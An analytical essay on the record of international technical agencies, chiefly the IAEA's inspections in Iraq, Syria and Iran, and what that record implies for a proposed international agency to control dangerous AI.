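# How the IAEA, WHO and other international technical agencies have performed, and what that implies for international control of dangerous AI

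## What international technical agencies are and how their record can be judged

An international technical agency is a body that governments set up together and whose authority rests mainly on expertise. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Others include the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI developer OpenAI, said the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Scholars also draw on the nuclear model.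 Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and judged that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. Whether the IAEA is a good model for AI depends on how it and similar agencies have performed, especially when states lied to them or shut them out.

### How an agency works

Governments opened the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, for signature in October 1956, and the agency began work the next year. It had 178 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements. All members belong to the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each of them one vote. The Conference approves the budget and elects some of the members of the Board of Governors, a smaller body that decides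 what to do about a particular country.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, some of them chosen as the leading state in their region, and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking geography into account. This arrangement keeps the states with the most nuclear expertise inside the agency, but it also lets them judge other states regardless of their own conduct elsewhere. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) told the Board it was "unacceptable" that Russia, which holds one of the reserved seats, continued to violate another member's sovereignty and territory, but acknowledged that the Board had allocated those seats on the basis of the Statute. Governments have argued over the Board's membership for seven decades, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces that dispute through the archives.

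The secretariat is the agency's permanent staff, including its inspectors. It is headed by a director-general, whom the Board appoints for four years with the Conference's approval. Under the Statute, the staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the director-general works "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, which consists of governments. An accusation against a state therefore passes from inspectors, whose job is to follow the evidence, to governors, who vote as their governments instruct.

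The article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks that passage into steps. Inspectors report a breach to the director-general through the deputy in charge of safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The director-general sends the report to the Board, which makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to remedy it, and reports the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

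Only the UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorize military action, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such a decision. The IAEA's own penalties are weak by comparison. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of equipment and material, or suspend a state's membership rights. These penalties are unlikely to stop a government that wants a bomb more than it wants the agency's help. Wasil and colleagues describe the agency as supplying information and leaving others to act on it.

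In practice each of these steps is a political decision, even though the Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report that finding to the Security Council until September 2026. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that 23 members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstained. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China hold vetoes there.

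The Council has acted against Iran before, passing six resolutions that ordered it to suspend all uranium enrichment. In a November 2025 statement to the Board, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said these resolutions had come back into force that autumn. Russia and China dispute that they are in force.

Other agencies are organised in similar ways but have different powers. WHO has an assembly, a board and a director-general much like the IAEA's, but no inspectors with a right of entry. Its rules oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks, and its experts travel only where a government lets them in. The OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA but went further in one way, by letting any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which the target may not refuse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change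 (IPCC) assesses published research and carries out no inspections. Its scientists are mostly volunteers, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

### The treaties behind the inspections

Most of the IAEA's inspection work now comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, after the agency was founded. The treaty is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, while every other country that joined gave up the right to acquire one and agreed to IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five pledged to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

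Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so the states that the NPT exempts from its main prohibition can also block any penalty for breaking it. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

A state without nuclear weapons carries out its side of the bargain through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material and where it is kept, and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check those accounts by weighing and sampling material, attaching seals and installing cameras. Their access is narrower than the agency's founders intended. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" where the agency has supplied material or is supporting a project. Under the later agreements, routine inspections go to agreed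 points inside declared facilities, so a government can hide a whole building without falsifying anything the inspectors would check.

Most of the worry concerns enriched uranium, which has a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. A country that has reached 60% has already done nearly all the work of separating the isotopes to reach 90%, because most of the uranium-238 has been removed by then. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 24 at 4% enrichment, four at 20%, and less than one at 60%.

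The IAEA measures the danger of such stocks in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (20% or more), 25 kg of the uranium-235 contained in the material. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks of June 2025. Sixty per cent of that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which is where the figure of ten weapons in Murphy's report comes from. The unit is an accounting threshold with little bearing on bomb design, and some American critics have long argued that it is too high because a skilled designer could manage with less. Still, it defines how large a discrepancy in the books inspectors must be able to notice.

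The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 members, including the great powers. They may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have while OPCW inspectors verify the destruction. Chemicals for purposes such as medicine and research remain legal, so inspectors often have difficulty determining what a plant is for, because the same plant can serve a legitimate industry or a weapons programme.

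### Advising, overseeing and holding

Agencies differ in how much responsibility, or stewardship, they take for a dangerous technology. Stewardship can be divided into three degrees. An agency may advise by collecting evidence and recommending standards, oversee those who hold the technology by inspecting them and reporting what it finds, or hold the technology itself.

The IPCC only advises. WHO mostly advises too, though its members have accepted some binding duties to report. The OPCW's role is oversight. The IAEA's Statute provides for advice, oversight and custody of nuclear material. Under Article IX, members can hand material over to the agency, which must then guard it in its own depots against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". The drafters were worried enough about seizure to forbid the agency from concentrating large amounts in any one country or region, and they specified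 that "staff" includes guards. Member states have rarely used this part of the Statute, and the IAEA became an overseer almost by default.

Mistakes do more harm as the degree rises. A mistaken adviser misleads governments, but they can consult somebody else. An overseer that misses a secret plant does more harm, because its clean report may falsely reassure neighbouring countries. A holder that fails loses control of the dangerous material itself, but a holder does not have to find out what a reluctant government is doing with the material it holds. Proposals for AI range from scientific panels to an agency that would keep the most dangerous systems in its own hands, so a good record at one degree is only weak evidence about another.

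### Four questions

Four narrow questions are more useful for judging these cases than the broad question of whether the agency worked. Did the agency detect the problem? Did it say so? Was it believed? Did anyone act? Detection depends mostly on inspectors and their rights of access. Reporting depends on the secretariat's courage and on the governing body, which may withhold a report or vote it down. Governments decide whether to believe the agency and whether to act.

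A country could build a secret enrichment plant and get a nuclear bomb whether or not inspectors detect the plant. In one case, inspectors visit the country's declared reactors every year, find the records in order and never learn of the plant. In another, they wipe a cloth along a ventilation duct and find specks of enriched uranium on it. The director-general reports the finding within weeks, the Board votes and foreign ministries accept the evidence, but a single veto in the Security Council blocks the draft resolution on sanctions.

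The two stories call for different remedies, though a newspaper might describe both as failures of the IAEA. In the first, wider access, better instruments or a tip from an intelligence service might have changed the outcome. In the second, the inspectors did their whole job, and doubling their number would have changed nothing. The fault lies with the state that cast the veto, or with the people who decided decades earlier that enforcement should go through the Security Council, where five states have a veto. A new agency that relied on the Council in the same way would have the same weakness, however good its sensors were.

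Real cases are less tidy, partly because the four steps affect one another. A government that expects no penalty has little reason to keep admitting inspectors, so a failure to act can lead to a later failure to detect. Military force can also end access. Iran has not let inspectors back into the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed, and Murphy reports that nobody can say how much of the 440.9 kg survived. Detection is also hard to credit to one party. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian exile group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and that inspectors then went in and established breaches. For the IAEA, that is perhaps half a success at the first step. The questions must also cover cases where an agency finds nothing, since it can report this correctly and still not be believed.

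### The cases nobody sees

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Some 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements. It would be unsound to conclude from these two numbers that the system works about 97% of the time, or from the history of the six cases that it hardly works at all.

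An agency's failures become public, but the cheating it deters does not, because no government announces that it considered building a secret plant and dropped the idea for fear of getting caught. This makes agencies look worse than they are. Other errors make them look better. Many of the 180 never wanted a bomb, so their good behaviour owes nothing to inspectors, and some cheating may have gone undiscovered. Among the six, Romania's new government reported the secret work of the dictatorship it had replaced, and Libya gave up its programme after private talks with Washington and London, so neither case shows that inspectors could have caught a government determined to hide.

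Cases like Iraq and North Korea can therefore show which step between detection and action failed, and sometimes why, but not how often the whole process works.

Comparing agreements that have inspectors with agreements that do not partly solves the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues take this, alongside the experience of the IAEA and OPCW, as evidence that verification is essential. That is probably right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a hall full of centrifuges, and inspectors with the IAEA's powers might not have found the Soviet programme.

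## Iraq: the weapons programme inspectors missed and the one they rightly said was gone

In Iraq the IAEA missed a large nuclear weapons programme and, twelve years later, correctly reported that there was none. Governments responded to the failure by giving inspectors wider powers. The correct report did not stop the United States and Britain from invading.

### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq's safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. The material of most concern was highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union and France had supplied as fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came twice a year, compared the fuel with Iraq's accounts and found it all there. They were right about the declared material, none of which was missing when inspectors counted it again after the 1991 Gulf War.

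Iraq had meanwhile built a second nuclear industry that used none of this fuel. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, counted at least five enrichment methods and put the cost at more than $1 billion. The most advanced was electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The United States used this method for the Hiroshima bomb but later dropped it as inefficient. It suited Iraq because the open literature described it well and the main equipment was not on any export-control list. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and began a replica further north. German experts helped another group with gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas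 at high speed.

Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997), which the agency commissioned, the site had more than 80 buildings besides the ones that inspectors visited. Routine inspections went only to agreed points, so inspectors had no right to enter the other buildings. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war inspection, recalled in PNNL's interview series *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that his predecessors went under heavy escort to two or three facilities and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid the rest.

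The IAEA could formally demand a "special inspection" anywhere in Iraq, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and it needed grounds to suspect a particular place. Governments that had such grounds did not share them. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the Iraq inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate and that the IAEA did not. But there was also much that intelligence services did not know. When an Iraqi scientist defected in early 1991 and described the electromagnetic programme, his claim sounded incredible.

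The IAEA also inspected Iraq's known reactor fuel too rarely to notice a theft quickly. It set the number of visits by the amount of fuel in each reactor, which was below one significant quantity, rather than by Iraq's total, which was above it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash programme to seize the fuel just after an inspection and turn it into a single bomb within six months. The work fell behind, and allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Fischer points out that counting the country's total would have meant at least four visits a year, enough to notice the theft within three months instead of six. More visits to the same rooms would probably not have exposed Tarmiya.

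### What inspectors found after the war

After its defeat, Iraq had to give inspectors powers that no government has accepted voluntarily. Under Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, the IAEA became responsible for nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy or remove documents, and take samples. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director-general, set up an Action Team that reported directly to him and worked outside the ordinary safeguards department.

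Iraq's first declaration listed only what the agency already knew about. In June 1991, guards turned inspectors away from a site while lorries drove off with parts of the electromagnetic separators, which the team later recovered. Perricos remembered that a veteran of the American wartime bomb project recognised the layout of Tarmiya from his old plant and sorted photographs of the site into two piles, one for each stage of enrichment. In September a team seized papers describing the weapons programme, then spent four days in a Baghdad car park because Iraqi officials would not let it leave with the papers.

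The IAEA's Board had already found Iraq in breach that July, its first such finding since safeguards began in 1959. By September 1994 inspectors had made 634 visits to 151 sites. They had supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment, 600 tonnes of special alloys and 32,500 square metres of buildings, and all the known highly enriched uranium had been removed from Iraq.

It is less certain how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, thought Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers read the captured papers in 1992 and judged that Iraq had been at least three years away from a crude weapon.

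Even with these powers, inspectors learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons effort, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. Some UNSCOM inspectors blamed the IAEA's timidity for lost leads, and the Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* argues this forcefully. Kelley makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the team blew up buildings and scrapped centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them. Iraqi officials later declined to answer questions about such items, saying inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed.

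The IAEA needed outside help to do this, because it employed no centrifuge specialists and had little expertise in weapons. It borrowed people from national laboratories and intelligence services, and Americans made up about 90% of the teams that seized the documents.

### The reform of safeguards

In July 1991 Blix told the Board that inspectors could uncover hidden programmes on three conditions: information about where to look (including governments' intelligence), a firm right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's backing if a state refused. Governments worked on the first two conditions for the next six years. The Council's president addressed the third in January 1992, declaring that its members would take "appropriate measures" over violations, but the Council never made this a binding commitment.

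Environmental sampling lets inspectors check a government's account of what happened in a building. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in microscopic particles. Enrichment and plutonium separation both leave traces that are hard to scrub away, so even after the equipment is gone, a sample can show what happened in a room. But inspectors first have to know which room to visit. Contamination can also produce false readings, and Kelley reports that this happened at the IAEA and led to wrong accusations against Iraq. The agency later tightened its procedures, and in 1995 it completed a clean laboratory.

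Satellite images, trade data, published research and tips from governments help the IAEA decide where to inspect. In 1993, states also began voluntarily reporting exports of specialised nuclear equipment. The IAEA has no spies and cannot search whole countries without leads, so intelligence from its members is valuable. But those members choose what to share and have their own reasons for sharing it.

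The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, requires a state that accepts it to tell the agency what every building on a nuclear site is for, and lets inspectors go in to check. The state must also report certain work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and allow limited access to the factories involved. If Iraq had been under such a protocol in the 1980s, it would have had to lie about dozens of buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors could enter. Tarmiya, an undeclared plant far from any declared site, would still have been hard to find without a tip.

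During the negotiations, some European governments objected that the plan threatened commercial secrets and that only the more responsible states would sign up. The second objection has proved partly right, because the Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 144 states with one in force at the end of June 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EU, bringing the total to at least 146. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024.

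Even among the 137 states that had both agreements in 2024, the agency could conclude for only 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to its own summary, reproduced in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared, because it was still looking into whether they had anything else.

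### Spying under UNSCOM's cover

UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding weapons from it, and UN resolutions invited governments to help. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane in UN colours and briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they flew in. By the later 1990s UNSCOM was itself eavesdropping on Iraq's security services. Time reported that the inspector Scott Ritter obtained scanners from Israel's Mossad, and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks.

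In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used this eavesdropping for its own ends. The units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the intercepts reportedly helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. As Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts, US officials replied that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment and that Iraq was to blame for giving both jobs to the same people. That defence did not apply to a second operation, revealed in March, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they did this without UNSCOM's knowledge and for a purpose unrelated to its mandate.

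Iraq stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, months before newspapers reported the spying, and the UN withdrew its staff just ahead of the December strikes. The spying therefore did not end the inspections by itself, but the reports showed that a complaint Iraq had made for years was partly true, and they made it harder to arrange the inspectors' return. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced that he would not seek another term, and in December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

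The IAEA also lost its monitoring system in 1998, because its inspectors relied on UNSCOM for transport and left with it. From then until late 2002, IAEA teams came once a year to check the seals on declared material at Tuwaitha, roughly the arrangement that had failed before 1991 (IAEA 2002). Harrer's *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme* (2014) argues that the lost monitoring system could have contained any attempt to rebuild the weapons programme. Without it, even well-informed outsiders such as Albright, who had taken part in the inspections, feared that Iraq was rebuilding. He warned in an October 2002 revision of his history that Iraq might be making steady progress towards a bomb.

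### Right in 2003, and overruled

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to comply. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, led the nuclear work, while Blix now led UNMOVIC, which handled the other weapons. By 7 March 2003, when ElBaradei reported to the Security Council, his teams had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, went through the American and British evidence item by item.

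Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm across. American officials said they were for centrifuges, and suspicion centred on the fine tolerances Iraq wanted. Iraq said the tubes were for a rocket it was copying. The IAEA brought in centrifuge engineers and read the design papers, purchase records and committee minutes. It found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed them as the project struggled. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges and would have needed considerable redesign to work in them.

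Inspectors also examined documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. They compared the format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were forged. "We fell for it," one US official said, according to Democracy Now! (2003).

ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He did not claim certainty, and said the work would continue. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, repeated the claim about the tubes at the same meeting. On 16 March Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Saddam Hussein was doing. It did have that record, but from a time when inspectors saw only a handful of rooms at Tuwaitha. ElBaradei recalls in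 his memoir *The Age of Deception* (2011) that the next morning the US mission in Vienna advised him to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. Its first two leaders were former UN inspectors David Kay, who had led the team in the Baghdad car park, and Charles Duelfer, Butler's former deputy. The group concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, although Saddam Hussein hoped to recover the capability once sanctions ended. The group also accepted that the tubes were for rockets.

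Supporters of the war had a fair point that the inspectors got access partly because of the threat of invasion, though the invasion soon ended their work. ElBaradei himself suggested that Iraq's recent cooperation might be the result of growing international pressure, which by then included an army on the country's border. The inspectors could also build on seven years of earlier inspections, which a new agency would lack.

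### South Africa, Libya and Syria

The reformed IAEA has had few chances to find a hidden programme unaided, and in three other well-known cases somebody else got there first.

South Africa built its bombs outside the NPT, so keeping them secret broke no agreement with the IAEA. Soviet and American satellites spotted a test site in 1977, but the full account came from the government, which announced in 1993 that it had already dismantled its arsenal. The IAEA had to check that account. Kelley, the agency's only weapons engineer at the time, did the weapons part in about 30 days of fieldwork. Accounting for the uranium took far longer, and the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency also lost its day-to-day files on the visits.

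Western intelligence services exposed Libya's programme by watching the Pakistani-run smuggling network that supplied it. In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts, and in December Libya admitted to the programme. It also volunteered bomb drawings that those services had not known about. The IAEA verified the programme's extent but refused to store the drawings because it could not keep them securely, so they went to the United States and Britain. Libya's cooperation faded once sanctions were lifted.

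Israeli intelligence discovered Syria's secret reactor at Dair Alzour, also called al-Kibar, and Israel bombed it in September 2007 without telling the IAEA. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, but Syria then blocked further access for years and the investigation stalled. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, and the Security Council took no action.

In 2024 Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples again, which contained traces of uranium (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. The following month the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, saw several tons of natural uranium metal at an undeclared site outside Damascus and a large stock of graphite at another (Axios,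 *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026). Excavation was under way at Dair Alzour, and Grossi said it confirmed the agency's long-standing view that Syria had been secretly building a reactor there.

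## Iran: two decades of inspection, from Natanz to the wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran argued with inspectors but kept admitting them, on changing terms, for more than twenty years, whereas Syria shut them out soon after they found something. Iran's case is therefore better evidence of what inspectors can do in a country that partly cooperates. The inspectors measured Iran's declared uranium to within a few kilograms, but others usually found the hidden sites first. Since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting, the IAEA has been unable to say where Iran's most dangerous material is.

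### From Natanz to Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the government, announced in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites. One, near the town of Natanz, was an enrichment plant with underground halls for some 50,000 centrifuges. The other, at Arak, was for making heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium. American intelligence had probably been watching both sites already. Iran said the plants were for a civilian power programme. It said it could not rely on foreign fuel because it had bought into the French-led enrichment company Eurodif in the 1970s and never received any uranium from it.

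Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach. Under the original wording of a rule called Code 3.1, a state had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz had none yet. But Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. For months it kept inspectors from taking samples at the workshop, and it refitted the building in the meantime. Inspectors still found enriched uranium when they swabbed the building in August 2003, and Iran then admitted the tests.

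Some of the particles were highly enriched, which looked like evidence of bomb material. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan, where the parts came from, later gave the IAEA some components for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

ElBaradei reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years, but that there was so far no evidence of a link to a weapons programme. American officials ridiculed his statement about the lack of evidence. The statement accurately described what the agency had found, but it gave a misleading picture of Iran, which the agency later concluded had been running a coordinated weapons effort until about that time.

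The Board waited almost two years to call this non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over a suspension of enrichment. According to the advocacy group NIAC, it made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium, and asked for a report to the Security Council the following February. Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and passed four rounds of sanctions by June 2010. Iran responded to the referral by withdrawing from the Additional Protocol, which it had applied voluntarily since December 2003, so the inspectors lost some of their access.

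Iran had also accepted a stricter Code 3.1 in 2003, which obliged it to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old wording. In September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that their intelligence services had known about it for some time. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb in about a year. Iran said it had met the 180-day deadline in the old wording. The agency replied that a state could not drop an agreed rule by itself.

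### The evidence of weapons work

In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed account of work in Iran that could contribute to a nuclear bomb, covering 12 areas from detonators to missile warheads. Much of it rested on documents from other governments, which the agency judged "overall, credible" because independent sources agreed on the people, dates and technical content. Iran called the documents forgeries.

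The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) evaluated this material after Iran had answered the agency's questions. It concluded that Iran had pursued a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of any such work after 2009.

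The investigation at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, had mixed results. Other governments had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to a bomb. In February 2012, the agency asked to visit the building. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping away soil. Inspectors entered the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. Their samples did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives there. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove that the building had been used for anything else. The agency judged that Iran's work on the site had "seriously undermined" verification.

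The Board closed the file that December, as the new nuclear deal required. The timetable required Iran only to answer questions on schedule, whether or not the answers were true. The agency's investigation then paused, and a new one began in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

The new leads came from Israel, whose agents had stolen Iran's archive of the old programme from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Inspectors sampled sites Iran had never declared and found uranium particles at three. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the three had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used undeclared material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The 2015 assessment had therefore missed several sites and some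 uranium. Its main conclusion, that the coordinated work stopped in 2003, has held up.

### Verifying the 2015 deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The negotiators based the limits on breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year so that other governments would have time to react.

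| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, all at Natanz | 10 years |

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. Each of Iran's old centrifuges did a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them did about 4,500. Starting from the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved around 900 units, leaving about 4,500, or about a year's work for those centrifuges.

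That calculation covers only a rush to build a bomb using known plants, and Iran's history suggested that it would use a secret one. A secret plant would need uranium and centrifuges, so the deal called for inspectors to monitor the output of Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and the manufacture of centrifuge rotors for 20. To cheat undetected, Iran would have needed a second, hidden version of the whole supply chain. At Natanz, instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment level continuously, electronic seals signaled tampering, and inspectors could visit every day.

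The deal also set deadlines for resolving disputes over suspicious sites. If Iran refused the agency access, they had 14 days to settle the dispute. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, which required five votes. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany together had five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not vote down a visit.

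Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean a building. The Kalaye case suggests this objection is weak where uranium is involved, but the Parchin case suggests it is strong for explosive tests or computer work. The IAEA did not use the procedure. When Iran refused access to two old sites in early 2020, the agency took the matter to its Board and got in several months later.

The deal also kept a veto from blocking enforcement. Under an arrangement known as snapback, any party that thought Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back.

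The limits took effect in January 2016. The IAEA reported on them every quarter and found Iran within the limits on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded a separate 130-tonne limit on heavy water, by less than one tonne each time, and then came back under it. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, objecting to its expiry dates and to Iran's missiles and regional conduct, which the deal did not cover. The next day Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director-general, said Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. As in Iraq in 2003, a favourable finding by inspectors did not determine US policy.

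### Losing the cameras

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them one after another. It passed the stockpile limit in July 2019, reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. It did this openly, and inspectors reported each step within days.

Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages from 2021. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier nuclear weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament responded with a law that curtailed inspections if sanctions stayed in place. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the stricter Code 3.1 and the nuclear deal's extra monitoring. For a time the cameras in its centrifuge workshops continued to run, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras, and in September 2023 it barred several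 of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

As a result, the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. Returning inspectors can count the centrifuges in front of them, but they cannot tell how many others Iran made and moved while they were away. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) had already recorded this loss for centrifuge production before Iran was bombed.

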